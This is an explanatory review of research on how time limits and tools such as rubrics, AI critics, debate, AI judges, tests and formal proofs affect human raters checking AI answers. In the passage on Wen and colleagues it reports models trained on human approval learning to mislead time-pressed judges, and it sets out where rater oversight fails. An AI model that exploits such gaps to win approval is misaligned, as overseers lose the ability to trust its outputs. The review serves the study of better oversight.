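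Lim and colleagues reanalysed an earlier image study that had no time limits and found that about 95% of participants spent longer, on average, on their wrong answers than on their right ones. They suggest that a limit does little harm on the images people are slow to judge, since people would have got many of them wrong anyway. This makes sense for a blurry photo, which won't get clearer with more time. The argument is weaker for fact-checking, where another minute may be enough to find the source that settles the question.

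### Passages, programs and mathematics

Judges with short limits did much worse on longer material. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct, while an AI model argued for one of them. The passages averaged roughly 3,750 words, nearly 16 minutes of reading at an ordinary speed. The judges used the full three minutes and were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same study, ten students had up to ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. They took nine minutes on average and misjudged 31% of the programs.

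The study had no group with more time, so it can't show how many of these errors extra minutes would have prevented. But the people who determined the correct answers to the reading questions had no time limit, and a judge who has time to read only a fifth of a passage can easily miss the sentence that matters. Wen and colleagues also found that further training aimed at human approval raised the time-limited judges' error rate.

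How a model writes affects how much a person can check in a given time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each AI solution to a grade-school maths problem, without scratch paper or a calculator. That is enough time to read about 180 words, and the researchers acknowledged in the instructions that judges might not get through everything. Across nearly 16,000 judgments, people could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. When OpenAI trained the model only to reach correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became long and hard to follow, and the judges became slower and less accurate.

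OpenAI also trained a version whose solutions had to convince a much smaller AI model. People judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. It solved substantially more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the version trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The researchers have yet to measure the benefit to human readers.

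| Source | Task | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddalena and colleagues | Judge whether a document fits a search | Various limits, or none | Best at 25 to 30 seconds |
| Rahbariasl | Judge whether a document fits a search | 15, 30 or 60 seconds | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Name a dog's breed | 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds of viewing | 11.7%, 2.2% and 4.0% errors |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Judge a school maths solution | 45 seconds | Accuracy depended on how the model wrote |
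| Wen and colleagues | Choose an answer about a long passage | 3 minutes | 41% to 43% errors before further training |
| Wen and colleagues | Judge whether a program works | 10 minutes | 31% errors before further training |

### When raters set their own pace

Fast raters aren't necessarily careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories, and each person's median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest must have read about 500 words a minute, twice the ordinary speed, or skipped some of the text. But leaving out that person's ratings changed the overall result no more than leaving out those of some slower raters. Judging stories is a matter of taste, though, so a fast reader can't miss a false claim as a fact-checker can.

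Recorded times are hard to interpret because people slow down for difficult items. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people checked AI-suggested annotations, time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for other differences, people who took longer were more accurate and corrected more of the AI's mistakes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling tweets. They sped up most at the start, while their agreement held steady. Their agreement fell most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off.

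A Google DeepMind study may show a clearer effect of time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited through Prolific to check single sentences from Gemini's answers. In the first round, they completed 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, raters completed 13.0 an hour, or one every 4.6 minutes, and those without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, but the raters also spent nearly twice as long on each sentence. The comparison is rough because the later speed includes raters who also had to read the AI's help.

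For code, most of the evidence on time pressure comes from programmers' own accounts. Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of hackathons, said they preferred to review AI code in small pieces but accepted larger contributions with less checking when time was short. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers under time pressure inspected changes hastily and were more likely to miss defects. Raters on commercial projects also say that short limits make them less accurate.

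### Do the errors average out?

A developer can tolerate many wrong judgments because it never relies on just one. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes an extreme version of this approach, a method that makes people judge so fast that mistakes are inevitable and then corrects the mistakes statistically.

The same reasoning applies to reward models, which learn from thousands of comparisons at once. Suppose answers with some feature, such as a correct citation, are better in a share w of comparisons, and raters pick the wrong answer at random with probability e. The share of comparisons these answers win is then:

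observed share = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w

If e is below 50%, a larger w still produces a larger observed share, so the reward model can learn that the feature is good. But the errors make differences in the observed share smaller, so the developer needs more comparisons. When w is near 50%, measuring it as precisely as with error-free raters takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many.

Suppose raters get 10% of comparisons wrong when they have 15 minutes for each, and 30% wrong when they have three. With 15 minutes, they need 1.56 comparisons to provide as much information as one error-free comparison, which takes 23 minutes. With three minutes, they need 6.25 comparisons, which takes 19 minutes. Under these assumptions, the three-minute limit gives the developer more information for its money. If the error rate at three minutes were 35%, the raters would need 33 minutes, and the 15-minute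 limit would be better value.

This is a strong case for short limits, but it depends on the errors being random. A majority vote shows what happens when they aren't. If each of five raters is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are right is:

chance = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if a flaw is hard to see quickly, so that each rater is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further.

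| Raters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 59% | 41% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% | 31% |

Averaging ratings reduces random error but not errors that raters share. If rushed raters judge certain items correctly only 45% of the time, giving each rater a few extra minutes that raise accuracy to 55% would help more than adding any number of rushed raters.

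An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem. Suppose individual raters are right 70% of the time on 80% of comparisons, but only 45% of the time on the other 20%, which contain a flaw. With one rater per comparison, 65% of the verdicts are right. Taking the majority verdict of five raters raises this to 75%, so the vendor can truthfully report an improvement even though the verdicts on the flawed answers got worse. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn to prefer answers with that kind of flaw.

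### Several raters per item

Extra raters help less in practice than the formula predicts. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence in their first round. Taking the majority raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, while the majority of five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would have been right about 90% of the time. Many raters evidently got the same sentences wrong.

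In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how many raters are needed for a stable score. People scored pairs of chatbot answers, spending 79 seconds on each pair. A single rater's scores were unreliable, three or four raters gave moderate reliability, and about nine gave nearly good reliability. Nine raters spending 79 seconds each take about 12 minutes in total, so a short task may not save much rater time if a developer needs a reliable score.

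A reliable score is one that another group of raters would probably repeat, but it can still be wrong. Broukhim and colleagues' raters favoured the answer they saw second and also favoured longer answers. Showing the answers in random order cancels out the order bias across many ratings, but not the length bias, because the same answer is longer for every rater.

Disagreement between raters can help show which items need more time. Lim and colleagues suggest giving the images on which people disagree to more raters or allowing more time for them. When three people saw each image for 0.1 seconds, 89 of the 250 images didn't get a clear enough majority and needed another look. Over 99% of the labels for the other 161 were right.

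This works less well for hidden flaws. If only one rater in ten notices a flaw, all five raters miss it 59% of the time, and the vendor sees perfect agreement. So someone with plenty of time also has to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. More time doesn't bring full agreement either. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed only 71% of the time.

### Rubrics

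With a rubric, raters don't have to work out what a good answer needs. A doctor could spend an hour listing what an answer about a blood-pressure drug should contain, including the lower dose for people with kidney disease. A rater without medical training could then check in a minute or two whether the answer includes each point.

But someone has to check the rubric too. If the doctor forgets the exception for kidney disease, every rater who follows the rubric will approve an answer that omits it, and adding raters won't help. Raters may also miss false statements elsewhere in the answer if they only have time to check the required points.

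Rubrics don't always save time or improve accuracy. The lawyers in the *JudgmentBench* study were slower and less accurate with a rubric than when they compared two pieces of work. Rubrics probably help most where experts can agree in advance on what a correct answer contains, as with the marking schemes for competition proofs.

### AI critiques and evidence

An AI critic reads an answer and lists possible faults for the rater to consider. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of one such critic, CriticGPT, on code. Contractors hid bugs in ChatGPT's code, and other contractors tried to find them. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they still caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers'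 shorter comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. A longer time limit alone might not have helped much.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless". But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who used its critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

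Newer AI critics also make incorrect criticisms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but 82% to 86% of their points were correct, compared with 92% of the human's. A rater who accepted every AI criticism would be wrong about roughly one in six.

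A rater who has only a few minutes may accept an AI verdict without checking it. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and quotations from sources but no AI verdict. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the AI was right and worse than unaided raters if it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. After the raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

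Explanations from the model that wrote the answer can have a similar effect. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged AI answers to competition-style maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With so few students, the difference may be due to chance, but the explanations weren't much help.

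Some researchers have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides. The results are mixed:

- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong on more than two questions in five.
- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.
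- *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested other kinds of structured AI help and found no overall advantage over simply letting people consult the model.
- Jain and colleagues' version of debate didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because raters had to read twice as much text as with any other form of help.

Debates also take time to read, so they work poorly under a short limit. Quotations from sources seem to be the safest help for a rater in a hurry, but the rater still has to judge whether the source is trustworthy and whether it supports the whole claim.

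### AI judges

An AI judge can replace human raters for some or all items. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker, which searched the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the researchers accepted the AI's confident verdicts and sent the 280 least certain of 1,918 sentences to people who had its search results and evidence.

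It also saved human time. At the speeds the study reports, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence would take about 420 hours for all the sentences and about 100 hours for only the 280 uncertain ones. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same data they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on other data.

People still have to check some of the AI's confident verdicts. The study's figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged without a human rater, and that these mistakes made up about three-quarters of the combined system's remaining errors.

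AI judges can also miss faults in code that running it would reveal. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared versions of a small code-writing model, some of whose answers weren't valid Python. Each version got many attempts per question and succeeded if the judge approved at least one. With 128 attempts per question, an AI judge that read the answers without running them could barely tell the versions apart. Running the code still showed clear differences between them. The judge was a 2024 model, so current ones may do better.

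The best judge also depends on the task, so a developer who tests only overall accuracy can miss differences between judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), judges based on Claude and Gemini had statistically indistinguishable overall accuracy, but Claude detected 84% of planted defects and Gemini 75%.

In mathematics, experts can check an AI judge's objections much faster than they can check every proof. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged and confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the judge had flagged the omission of a case that the theorem didn't require. The experts also checked 18 of the 371 proofs in one of the judge's other categories. Even if a random sample of that size contains no mistakes, up to about 15% of the category could still be wrong.

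### Automatic tests

Tests can run in seconds and give the same result every time, but they cover only what their writer thought of. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts customers by surname, and the only test uses Ann Lee and Bob Shaw. A program that sorts by first name passes, because both orders put Ann Lee first. Rerunning the test wouldn't expose the mistake, but a person reading the test might notice the problem in half a minute and add Zoe Adams.

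AI can also write tests, which saves time, but people still need to read them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that AI-written tests often run and pass but are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may misread the request in the same way both times.

Tests work best as a first filter. They can reject crashing programs before a rater sees them, which leaves more time for the programs that pass. For those, someone still has to compare the tests with the request and look for problems the tests don't measure. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed, so this second check is a lot of work.

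### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can cover every case, including those that no tester would think of. The author writes the claim and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) compares an imaginary AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct, with one that writes only ten a year, each with a formally verified proof. It argues that the second is more useful for building further mathematics, because nobody knows which of the first system's papers are wrong, and checking a paper may be hardly easier than writing it.

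With a proof checker, a person no longer has to follow the proof but still has to check what it proves. Suppose someone verifying a sorting program states the requirement as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The person also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

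Translating a claim into a formal language takes time and skill. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), participants formalised six mathematical problems and their proofs, with AI help for half of them. The recordings of seven participants total more than 80 hours, or about two hours per problem if everyone attempted all six. Experienced Lean users then graded by hand whether the statements and proofs were accurate.

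AI systems can write formal proofs too, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original claim. Kallel and El Louadi report that after four weeks, mathematicians hadn't settled whether the two matched for one of OpenAI's August 2026 results.

The exact wording matters for software too. Suppose a proof shows that certain test programs, which use a library and run one task at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A developer using the library still has to decide whether real inputs could be larger, whether the real software runs several tasks at once, and whether the test programs use the library the way customers do. The proof also doesn't cover whether the library gives the right answers. A rater could understand such a statement in a few minutes, but would need to know the software well to notice what it leaves out.
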